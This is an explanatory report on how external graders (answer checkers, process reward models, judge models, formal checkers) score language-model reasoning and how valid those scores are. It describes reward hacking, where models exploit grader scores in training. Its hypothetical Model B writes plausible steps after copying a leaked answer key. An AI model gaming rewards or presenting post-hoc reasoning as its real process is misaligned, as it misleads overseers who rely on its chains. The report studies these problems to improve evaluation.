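# Do external graders measure how well language models reason?

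## What is an external grader of reasoning, and what is it supposed to measure?

An external grader of reasoning is anything outside a language model that scores the reasoning the model writes before its answer. It can be a program that checks proofs, another language model, or a person. Researchers and AI developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, train models, compare models, and monitor what models do. What a grader should measure depends on the use. A mathematician who wants a correct proof needs to know whether the steps are valid. Someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on other questions also needs to know whether it reached its answer through those steps, which the text alone may not show.

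Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the term for the intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to a model's final output. They put a few worked examples before the question (eight for most of the arithmetic tests), and a sufficiently large model then wrote out its own steps in the same style, with no new training. With this method PaLM 540B, a Google model, reached the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. When the researchers moved the steps after the answer, accuracy dropped to about the level the models reached without steps. Writing the steps first therefore did help those models on those problems, on average. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain suggests how the model might have reached its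 answer, but they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

Newer models write much longer chains, because their training favours whatever leads to right answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training run. The model produced 16 attempts at each problem, a simple program marked the final answers, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable. The reward depended only on the final answer and on whether the reasoning stood between two required tags. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with passages of checking and starting again that nobody had taught the model directly. Training that rewards only the checked final answer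 is outcome-only training, which much of the literature calls RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards).

### Kinds of grader

The program in DeepSeek-AI's training run is an answer checker. For mathematics, it looks for the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known solution; for code, it runs the model's program against test cases. An answer checker ignores the steps, so using it to grade reasoning assumes that correct answers come from sound steps. Wei and colleagues checked this assumption by hand on 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems by LaMDA 137B, another Google model. They found the chain of reasoning sound in 48; in the other two, the model had reached the right number by coincidence.

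*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of chains with at least one step that departed from the text still ended in the correct answer. In one example, the model relied on memorised facts that happened to agree with the answer key, and in another it corrected itself a few lines later. This result does not contradict the figure from Wei and colleagues, which is a percentage of chains with correct answers, whereas the GRACE figure is a percentage of flawed chains. The GRACE result is still reason enough to want graders that examine the steps.

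A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, given the question and the steps so far. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra component on its last layer that outputs a number. A judge model is a general language model that needs no such training, only instructions or a rubric in its prompt. It may pass or fail the whole chain, look for the first faulty step, or judge one step at a time. Some graders fall between these types because they write an assessment and then convert it into a number.

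Formal checkers apply fixed rules to redo arithmetic, test whether a solution breaks a puzzle's constraints, or check a proof in a formal language. Some systems first translate ordinary sentences into formal statements so that a logic program can look for contradictions. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) recommend such mechanical checks wherever the problem permits them. They accept a judge with a rubric as a fallback, but want researchers to treat its verdicts as weaker evidence. People can also grade reasoning chains, as Wei and colleagues did, and process reward models often learn from human labels.

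### What the scores are for

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions, and the one the grader scores highest becomes the answer. A grader that can score unfinished work may also guide a search by identifying which partial solution to continue. Both uses require little more than a correlation between high scores and correct answers.

A grader is harder to rely on during training, because its score becomes the reward and training reinforces whatever raises it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without gaining the property the score is meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs.

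Most researchers have evaluated models by their answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the field's standard tests, at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored models at least partly by exact matching of answers, 17.1% by judge models and 13.0% by human ratings. The review covers benchmarks of every kind and stops in 2024, so it may understate how much researchers now use judge models to evaluate reasoning.

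*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) is a typical example of such use. To show that its training method improved more than final answers, the paper used several judge models to score the reasoning chains of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, on a sample of 100 exam-style questions before and after training. The judges gave marks from 1 to 5 for factuality, validity, coherence and utility, and each judge scored every sample eight times. Every judge gave higher marks on all four criteria after training.

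The remaining use is oversight, in which people or automated monitors read chains to check a solution or catch signs of misbehaviour. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) name two assumptions behind this practice in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The chain must reflect how the model got its answer, and it must be explicit enough to lead an outside verifier to the same answer, but a chain can meet either condition without meeting the other.

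### Two models and eighteen pens

Suppose two imaginary models are asked what 18 pens cost at three for £2. Both write the same chain of steps, 18/3 = 6 packs, then 6 × 2 = 12, and answer £12. Model A computes the answer through these steps. Model B takes 12 from a leaked answer key, without which it would have given a different answer. Model B's chain is post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps written after the model has in effect settled on its answer. Any grader that reads only the text will give both models the same grade, apart from chance variation, because the text is identical.

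The phrase "reasoning quality" runs together at least four properties, and the two models share only some of them.

| Property | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural correctness | Is each step true, and does it follow from what precedes it? | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility | How convincing does the chain look to a reader? | Convincing | Equally convincing |
| Causal dependence | Would the answer change if a stated step changed? | Yes | No |
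| Disclosure | Does the chain mention an influence known to have changed the answer? | No such influence | No, it omits the key |

Procedural correctness depends only on the text and the problem, so a copied proof is as correct as an original one. Lee and Hockenmaier use four narrower criteria: whether a step agrees with the information in the question (groundedness), whether it is free of errors (validity), whether earlier steps supply what it needs (coherence) and whether it helps reach the right answer (utility). If Model A had left out its first line, the statement 6 × 2 = 12 would still be true, but it would fail on coherence because no earlier step would explain the 6.

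### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Most later work relies on this distinction. They wrote before chain-of-thought prompting, when a common form of explanation was a heat map over the input words, but one of their examples is close to the present case. A developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and uses it to explain another model's decisions. The generator learns to produce what people would write, and its output need not reflect how the other model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, may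 take the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand that process and wouldn't need the explanation. People therefore rate plausibility instead. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the better-looking explanations would persuade them to accept the model's answer when it was right, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on the model's decisions.

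This is an opinion piece that relies on argument rather than experiment. Its argument seems to apply to judge models too, since a judge that receives only the chain has no more access to the process than a person has. It needs two qualifications for graders of steps. First, people are unreliable judges of faithfulness when they only read the chain, but a person who changes a step and observes the effect on the answer has evidence that the text does not contain. Second, a good grader can measure more than plausibility. A formal checker that recomputes 6 × 2 establishes correctness regardless of how fluent the prose is, and Jacovi and Goldberg's two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, do not cover correctness.

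They also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find inputs on which it misrepresents the model. They thought it more useful to ask whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs.

Faithfulness includes both causal dependence and disclosure, and a chain can have one without the other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful chain as a path from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and an unfaithful one as a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. Model B takes the shortcut if the leaked key is in its prompt. A model could mention the key in its first line and still not use the arithmetic below it. Conversely, according to work that Nwadike and colleagues review, a hint can affect the answer through the chain even if the chain never mentions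 it.

To find out whether an answer depends on a step, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input, the written steps or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and seeing what happens to the answer. A related method is to let the model continue many times from different points in its own chain of reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this method on a geometry problem in which two self-checking steps read much alike. One step did not change the probability of the model's eventual answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable judge models identified such consequential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the accuracy that the measurements would have allowed. The wording of a step therefore carries some, but far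 from all, of the information about its role.

These properties are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "faithfulness" in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and only sometimes the representation of a model's internal process. In GRACE, it means agreement with the supplied text. The definition in *FACT-E* (2026) covers the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content. Model B's chain is entirely faithful by the *FACT-E* definition but not by Jacovi and Goldberg's.

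### When a score is valid

"Validity" also has two uses. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain valid when its steps are correct and consistent. In testing theory, validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure, and from here on this report uses the word only in that sense. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the definition in the American professional standards for testing, which ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores. For example, a mathematics exam may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teachers.

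Scores of reasoning are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something that nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues distinguish the thing of interest, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, a set of school word problems, and an exact match with the right answer. A weakness in any of the three undermines the claim drawn from the score, yet only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while leaving out much of the property in question. Accurate figures can also mislead when someone collects them for one purpose and uses them as evidence for a different claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) documents this failure in deployed AI systems.

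The judges' marks for Qwen2.5-7B-Base are an example of this in reasoning. Eight repetitions and several judges make it fairly credible that the chains improved as texts. The researchers also took the marks as further evidence of "more reliable reasoning processes", but that is a claim about what the model does, and marks for the text are not enough to support it. The researchers conceded that judge models cannot replace human experts. On Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, however, marks from experts reading the same chains would not have supported the claim either. The framework in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) is more modest. It includes a score for contradictions between steps and does not assume that the chain records the model's process.

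Even a claim about correctness alone requires evidence about the grader. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different abilities, so a grader needs a separate test for each. The survey also warns that using one family of judge models both to supply the training reward and to measure the resulting improvement makes the test circular. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) treats the judge as a measuring instrument that needs its own validation, even if the idea behind it is well founded.

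In the pen example, a grader that reliably detects wrong steps gives a score that is valid for some purposes. A customer who wants to know what 18 pens cost can rely on that score, whichever model did the calculation. But an examiner who wants to know whether the model can still price pens without the answer key needs other evidence.

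## How do graders turn a chain of steps into a score?

A process reward model gives step t the score r_t = f(q, s_1, …, s_t), where q is the question, s_1, …, s_t are the steps so far and f is the trained model. The score is usually between 0 and 1. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) contrasts this model with an outcome reward model, which reads the complete solution and outputs one probability that the final answer is right. An outcome reward model, unlike an answer checker, has no answer key when it grades, so it has to judge from the text.

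The formula doesn't use anything the solving model computed while it wrote, so the two models in the pen example get the same score at every step. It also doesn't use later steps when scoring a step. A grader can therefore score a half-finished solution, but its score for a mistake in line four stays the same even if line nine corrects it.

Developers must first decide where a step ends. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, treat a blank line as the boundary and read the score from a small classification layer at that point. Other graders have no extra layer and score a step by the probability they assign to a word such as "Yes" after it.

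Training adjusts f to make its scores match a set of labels. For a step with label y_t and score r_t, the usual penalty is −[y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]. If the label is 1, the penalty is 0.02 for a score of 0.98 and 2.3 for a score of 0.10. The grader learns to predict whatever the labels record, so the meaning of r_t depends on where the labels come from.

### Labels from people and labels from sampling

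The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released. It contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative (+1, 0 or −1). According to the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also moves the solution forward, and every other step is negative. The body of the paper describes neutral slightly differently, as the label for ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that is technically still right. Under either description, +1 means that the labeller judged the step useful as well as correct. When the researchers scored solutions, they counted neutral as positive, which makes r_t closer to a simple estimate of whether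 the step is acceptable.

The labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one method. For most of the dataset, the labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random did.

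Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step in a solution to a problem with a known answer, they cut the solution off after that step. A separate language model then finished it eight times, and a program checked the eight answers. If six are right, the step's "soft" label is 6/8 = 0.75. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is. They trained their grader on the hard labels, which suited a standard language-model training setup. They obtained roughly 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 270,000 for MATH.

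The choice between the two labels can change whether a step is judged good. If one continuation in ten succeeds from a given step, the soft label will average 0.1. But the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%, so the hard label will count the step as good more often than not. Soft labels are also noisy. If the true success rate is 0.75, a sample of eight continuations will contain exactly six successes only about 31% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its grader on the count of successes out of 16 instead of treating the ratio as exact. The grader outputs an estimated success rate and a second number that indicates how far to trust the estimate.

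Sampling from every step also takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduced a system called OmegaPRM. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, OmegaPRM reduces this computation by using a binary search to find the error. If continuations from the middle of a solution can still reach the right answer, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half.

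### Eventual success and the first error

A continuation label measures how reachable the right answer is for a given completer from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to the pen problem begins with "18/3 = 5 packs". A competent completer may redo the division and reach £12 in most of its attempts, which gives a false step a high label. In a hard problem, a true and relevant first step gets a label of 0 if the completer is too weak to finish. A stronger completer could raise both labels without any change to the steps.

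The procedure in *Math-Shepherd* resembles the resampling that Du and colleagues used to find which steps affect a model's answer. But they let a model continue its own reasoning, while in *Math-Shepherd* one completer finishes solutions that various models wrote. The counts therefore describe what the completer can do with the text and don't show how the original model used it.

Graders thus have two different targets: the probability of eventual success, P(final answer right | q, s_1, …, s_t), which can rise and fall along a solution, and the location of the first error. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Because the correctness of a later step is hard to define when it builds on a false one, they label each opening stretch of a solution by whether it contains an error yet. The label can therefore switch from "no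 error" to "error" but not back.

Human labels belong only partly to the second kind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, which could be a step with false information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

Which target is better depends on the use. A search program has to estimate which of several partial solutions is most likely to reach a correct answer, and *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may overlook this likelihood. A teacher who wants to show a pupil what went wrong needs to find the first error. Some designs in the survey by Liu and colleagues score a step's correctness and its prospects separately.

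First-error labels work poorly on the long chains of newer models, because these models may make a mistake, detect it and start again. If every step after the error is counted as wrong, a solution that recovers looks as bad as one that does not. Jia and colleagues restrict their main treatment to reasoning without self-correction and convert other chains before applying it.

They also try to learn where errors occur from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. In preliminary experiments, they estimated an error probability p_t at each step, took the highest as the verdict on the whole solution, and trained on whether the answer was right. This failed because the model gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where it had the entire solution as input, which is enough to predict the answer. They instead use a weighted average in which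 step t has a weight proportional to e^(p_t/α). Steps with a high error probability dominate, but every step keeps some weight. A very small α brings back the maximum, and a very large one gives a plain average.

This method assumes that if the answer is right, every step is right. In *GRACE*, the benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, about half of the flawed chains ended in the correct answer, so the assumption would be poor there. It is probably safer in mathematics, where a false step more often leads to a wrong answer.

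### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N selection requires one number for each solution, which can be the minimum of the step scores, their product or the last score. For invented step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, these rules give 0.95, about 0.90 and 0.97 respectively. The rules can rank solutions in opposite orders, as two further invented solutions show.

| Rule | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 | Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.99, 0.75, 0.99 |
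|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Last score | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Taking the minimum step score, as Wang and colleagues did, favors solutions with no weak step. Length matters little, but a single mistaken low score can give a sound solution a low total score. Multiplying the scores favors solutions with high scores throughout, but also shorter ones. In the table, the product ranks a short solution with one doubtful step above a long one with none. Lightman and colleagues used the product and acknowledged a slight bias against solutions with many steps. The choice made little difference in their test, where the product led to the right answer on 78.2% of problems and the minimum on 77.6%. With an average, which Li and colleagues use, adding easy steps can make up for a bad one. Using only the last score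 favors solutions that end convincingly, and may miss doubtful steps in the middle.

How to combine step scores should depend on what the scores mean. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) shows when it is right to multiply them. It defines h_t as the probability that a solution goes wrong at step t, given that it has not gone wrong before, where going wrong means losing the possibility of reaching the right answer. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution of T steps never goes wrong is (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T). If each step's score is 1 − h_t, a product of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the solution never went wrong.

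Multiplying the scores makes no sense when a grader's score at step t already covers everything up to t. The last score then rates the whole solution, and multiplying would count the same uncertainty several times. The same applies to scores that estimate eventual success. In practice, developers often choose a rule by trying several. Lightman and colleagues found only small differences between rules, which suggests that the choice may matter little for selecting solutions, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read the combined score as a probability.

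### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of step labels and answer labels. Using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, they measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error was the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error was the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained a wrong step. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12 face masks. People judged trace error on 200 problems for each system.

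For each problem, a model trained to imitate human solutions wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them.

| Way of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Each grader helped a lot, but step labels added little to answer labels. The 0.9-point gap in trace error is far smaller than the uncertainty from annotator disagreement. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had only 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, and started the step grader from the answer grader's weights.

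Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the similarity. The answer-trained grader agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suspected that it found recognising a correct step easier than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because incorrect steps in mathematics seldom lead to correct answers. The source of feedback mattered more for the model that wrote the solutions than for the grader. A model trained only on whether its answers were right had a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to that of the imitating model, but its trace error was 19.8%, compared with the imitating model's 11.4%. The researchers also cautioned that written steps do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning.

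Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more labels and the harder MATH problems. They kept the solving model fixed and measured only how often each grader picked a correct solution. On 500 test problems with up to 1,860 solutions each, the step grader picked correctly 78.2% of the time, and it beat both the answer-trained grader and majority voting at every number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the step grader scored 72.9%, the answer-trained grader 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

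The two large graders had learned from different solutions, so comparing them was not a fair test of the labels. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small graders on identical solutions, using the large step grader in place of human labellers. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every dataset size. A small grader also did better when the large grader had labelled whole solutions as wrong for containing a bad step than when the labels came from checking the final answer. Some of the disadvantage of answer labels therefore came from solutions that were right by luck. The rest presumably came from not knowing where the error was.

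Lightman and colleagues attributed the conflict with the earlier result to scale, because in their data a little step supervision also did about as well as a lot of answer supervision. Problem difficulty probably contributes too. When Wang and colleagues tested graders on solutions from three models, the step grader beat the answer grader by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on the harder MATH. But both teams judged a grader by whether the solution it chose had the right answer, and a grader can do well on that test without finding the faulty step.

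### Judges, critiques and rubrics

A judge model gives its verdict as text, which then has to be converted into a number. The simplest way is to ask the model for a numerical score. Another is to have the grader write a critique that checks the solution line by line, then ask it whether the solution is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No" as the score. Liu and colleagues also describe one grader that writes a critique and then produces the score through a separate output layer, and another that writes and runs code as part of its check. In the direct comparisons they review, graders that write before scoring typically choose better solutions than graders built on the same model that output only a number. The graders that write first are slower and cost more to run.

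A grader's written critique gives a person something to inspect, but it is also a chain of thought. The grader's score might not depend on the objections in the critique, just as a solver's answer might not depend on its stated steps.

Rubrics make the standard explicit. A person or a model lists criteria, the judge assesses the solution against each, and a formula combines the results. This is useful for open-ended tasks, which have no answer to check, but the score depends on how good the list is. Suppose a rubric for the pen problem covers correct arithmetic, stated units and clear layout. A solution that misreads the offer as two pens for £3, and calculates 18/2 = 9 and 9 × 3 = £27, would meet all three criteria. Liu and colleagues find that rubrics typically omit requirements or include irrelevant criteria, and point out that fluent feedback can hide these faults.

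### Formal checkers

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes graders that predict whether a step is right from programs that check it. A trained step grader predicts, however detailed its output, and can make errors that are hard to see. A program applies stated rules, but only to what its formal language can express.

*VeriCoT* (2025) applies this idea to reasoning in ordinary language. It translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Z3, a program that tests whether formulas can be true together, then checks whether the new formula follows from those already established. If it does not, the system looks for premises in the source text that would support it.

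*VeriCoT* accepts a chain only if a consistent set of premises from the source text is enough to establish every step. Suppose the text states that every member gets a discount and that Ana is a member. The step "Ana gets a discount" follows. "Ana gets no discount" is a contradiction, and "Ana lives in Leeds" is ungrounded because nothing in the text supports it. A step that the system can't express in its logic counts as untranslatable.

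The output is a diagnosis of each failed step rather than a degree of confidence, although counting the accepted steps would give a score. Z3 checks a formula translated from the model's sentence, so if the translation is wrong, the verdict applies to a different claim. A sound step also fails if it can't be translated.

With proof assistants such as Lean, the author, human or machine, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language from the start, so the steps don't have to be translated afterward. A small program called the kernel checks that each inference obeys the rules of the logic. The result is pass or fail, and a single gap fails the proof. A pass is about the strongest evidence of procedural correctness available, but it covers only the formal text. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem states the original problem, and the kernel does not check any explanation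 the model also wrote in English.

Formal tools can supply labels for training graders as well as verdicts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mentions recent work that trains step graders on these labels instead of human annotation. The labels show whether a step holds, not how often a model succeeds when it continues from that step.

### Step graders in 2026

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the most direct source of training reward is now a program that checks the final answer or runs the code, where such a check is possible. Learned graders, rubrics and judges extend training to tasks without exact answers. Liu and colleagues find that step graders are often better than answer graders for selection and search in multi-step problems when reliable step scores are available. Their advantage is less clear when step scores are used as training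 rewards, partly because the scores are noisy and models learn to exploit them.

Li and colleagues recently tested selection on mathematics problems that combine text and pictures. A model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a grader chose the one with the highest average step score. With a trained grader of 14 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.75 percentage points over a single attempt. When the same model graded without that training, the gain was only 1.23 points. With a version of the grader that included reliability estimates, it was 9.04 points. They also used those estimates to stop writing new solutions once one was safely ahead, and to restart doubtful solutions from the step where the trouble seemed to begin. This used up to a third fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and slightly raised accuracy.

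Researchers have also extended step graders to agents, models that act through tools or websites over many turns. Unlike an arithmetic step, a click on a web page is often neither right nor wrong in itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that graders for agents have to estimate an action's merit from the eventual outcome, which is again a measure of reachability.

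## How well do graders find errors in reasoning?

Graders that read a chain's text should judge its procedural correctness better than any of its other properties, because procedural correctness depends only on the text and the problem. Best-of-N tests give limited evidence of this ability, so researchers also test graders on solutions with errors that experts have marked or that the researchers have planted.

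### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that researchers still use in 2026 to compare graders. The grader receives a mathematics problem and a solution with numbered steps. It must identify the earliest wrong step, or answer −1 if every step is correct. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the 3,400 solutions, to problems from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

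One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 replaces 208° with −28° using the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. In fact, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos(−28°) is about 0.88. Step 3 then replaces −28° with 28°, which is valid in itself but builds on the earlier error. Because it is debatable whether step 3 counts as correct, graders in this test only have to identify the earliest error, which here is step 2.

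Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled the solutions. PRM800K's labellers saw only the final answer, but these experts also had a reference solution, because without one they hesitated over hard problems. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave it the same label, and discarded about 30%. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions may well have been the hardest to grade, in which case graders' scores on the benchmark somewhat overstate their ability.

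The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy a on flawed solutions and its accuracy b on sound ones: F1 = 2ab/(a + b). It is low if either accuracy is low, so a grader that always answers −1 scores 0 even though it gets every sound solution right. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the first errors. Its F1 was 26.8, whereas a plain average would have been about 58.

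A step grader outputs scores, so researchers need a cut-off to turn them into a location. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step with an estimated probability below 0.5 as the error. These were some of the F1 scores in the original test:

| Grader | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average over all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Step grader, labels from sampling | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
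| Skywork-PRM-7B | Step grader | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step grader, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge model | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge model that reasons at length | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Judge model that reasons at length | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All the graders did worse on harder problems, and the step graders from outside the research team did much worse. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd grader located 14.2% of first errors, while o1-mini located 74.8% and correctly accepted 91.7% of the sound solutions. Zheng and colleagues think judges benefit from the chance to reason before they give a verdict. They attribute the step graders' weakness to labels produced by sampling. Such labels, they say, depend on the model that completes the solutions and are misleading if models often reach right answers through wrong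 steps.

On hard problems, models often reached a correct final answer through a wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues had thought that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers, and the GSM8K figure is consistent with this. The assumption fails at olympiad level, at least for the open models of 2024. Training a step grader on final answers alone, as Jia and colleagues do, also becomes unsafe at that level.

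Comparisons from 2026 still rely on older graders. *GPRM* (2026) describes a step grader that writes a verdict on each step, taking its earlier verdicts into account. The only proprietary judges in its ProcessBench table are GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, and o1-mini's average is the same 87.9. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the strongest grader overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 2025 step grader trained on many step labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports four F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version, which average about 73. A good small step grader is thus about 15 points behind o1-mini. Language models have become much better at mathematics since 2024, so a current one would probably beat o1-mini as a judge, but none of these comparisons tests that.

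### Planted errors

ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made on their own. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted the errors, so they knew where each one was and could compare a judge's responses to the same chain with and without it. They took 450 chains from PRM800K, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. In each chain, they picked one step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. One type of edit changes a number. For example, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24", which is true but is about the wrong quantity.

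The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one task, a judge saw the chain up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the steps before it. In the other, it saw the whole chain and had to name the first step that did not follow, or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike then repeated both tasks with the original chains to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
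|---|---|---|---|
| **Single step:** altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Difference, in points | 71.3 | 65.1 | 81.6 |
| **Whole chain:** altered chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Intact chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Difference, in points | 34.4 | 39.1 | 53.8 |
| Exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is more informative than the detection rate alone. This difference is 100 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags everything or flags at random. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but had the smallest difference on single steps, because it also flagged nearly a third of the sound ones.

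False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, then at the rates in the table, o4-mini would flag 92 of them and about 94 sound steps, so about half of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag 95 wrong steps and 266 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

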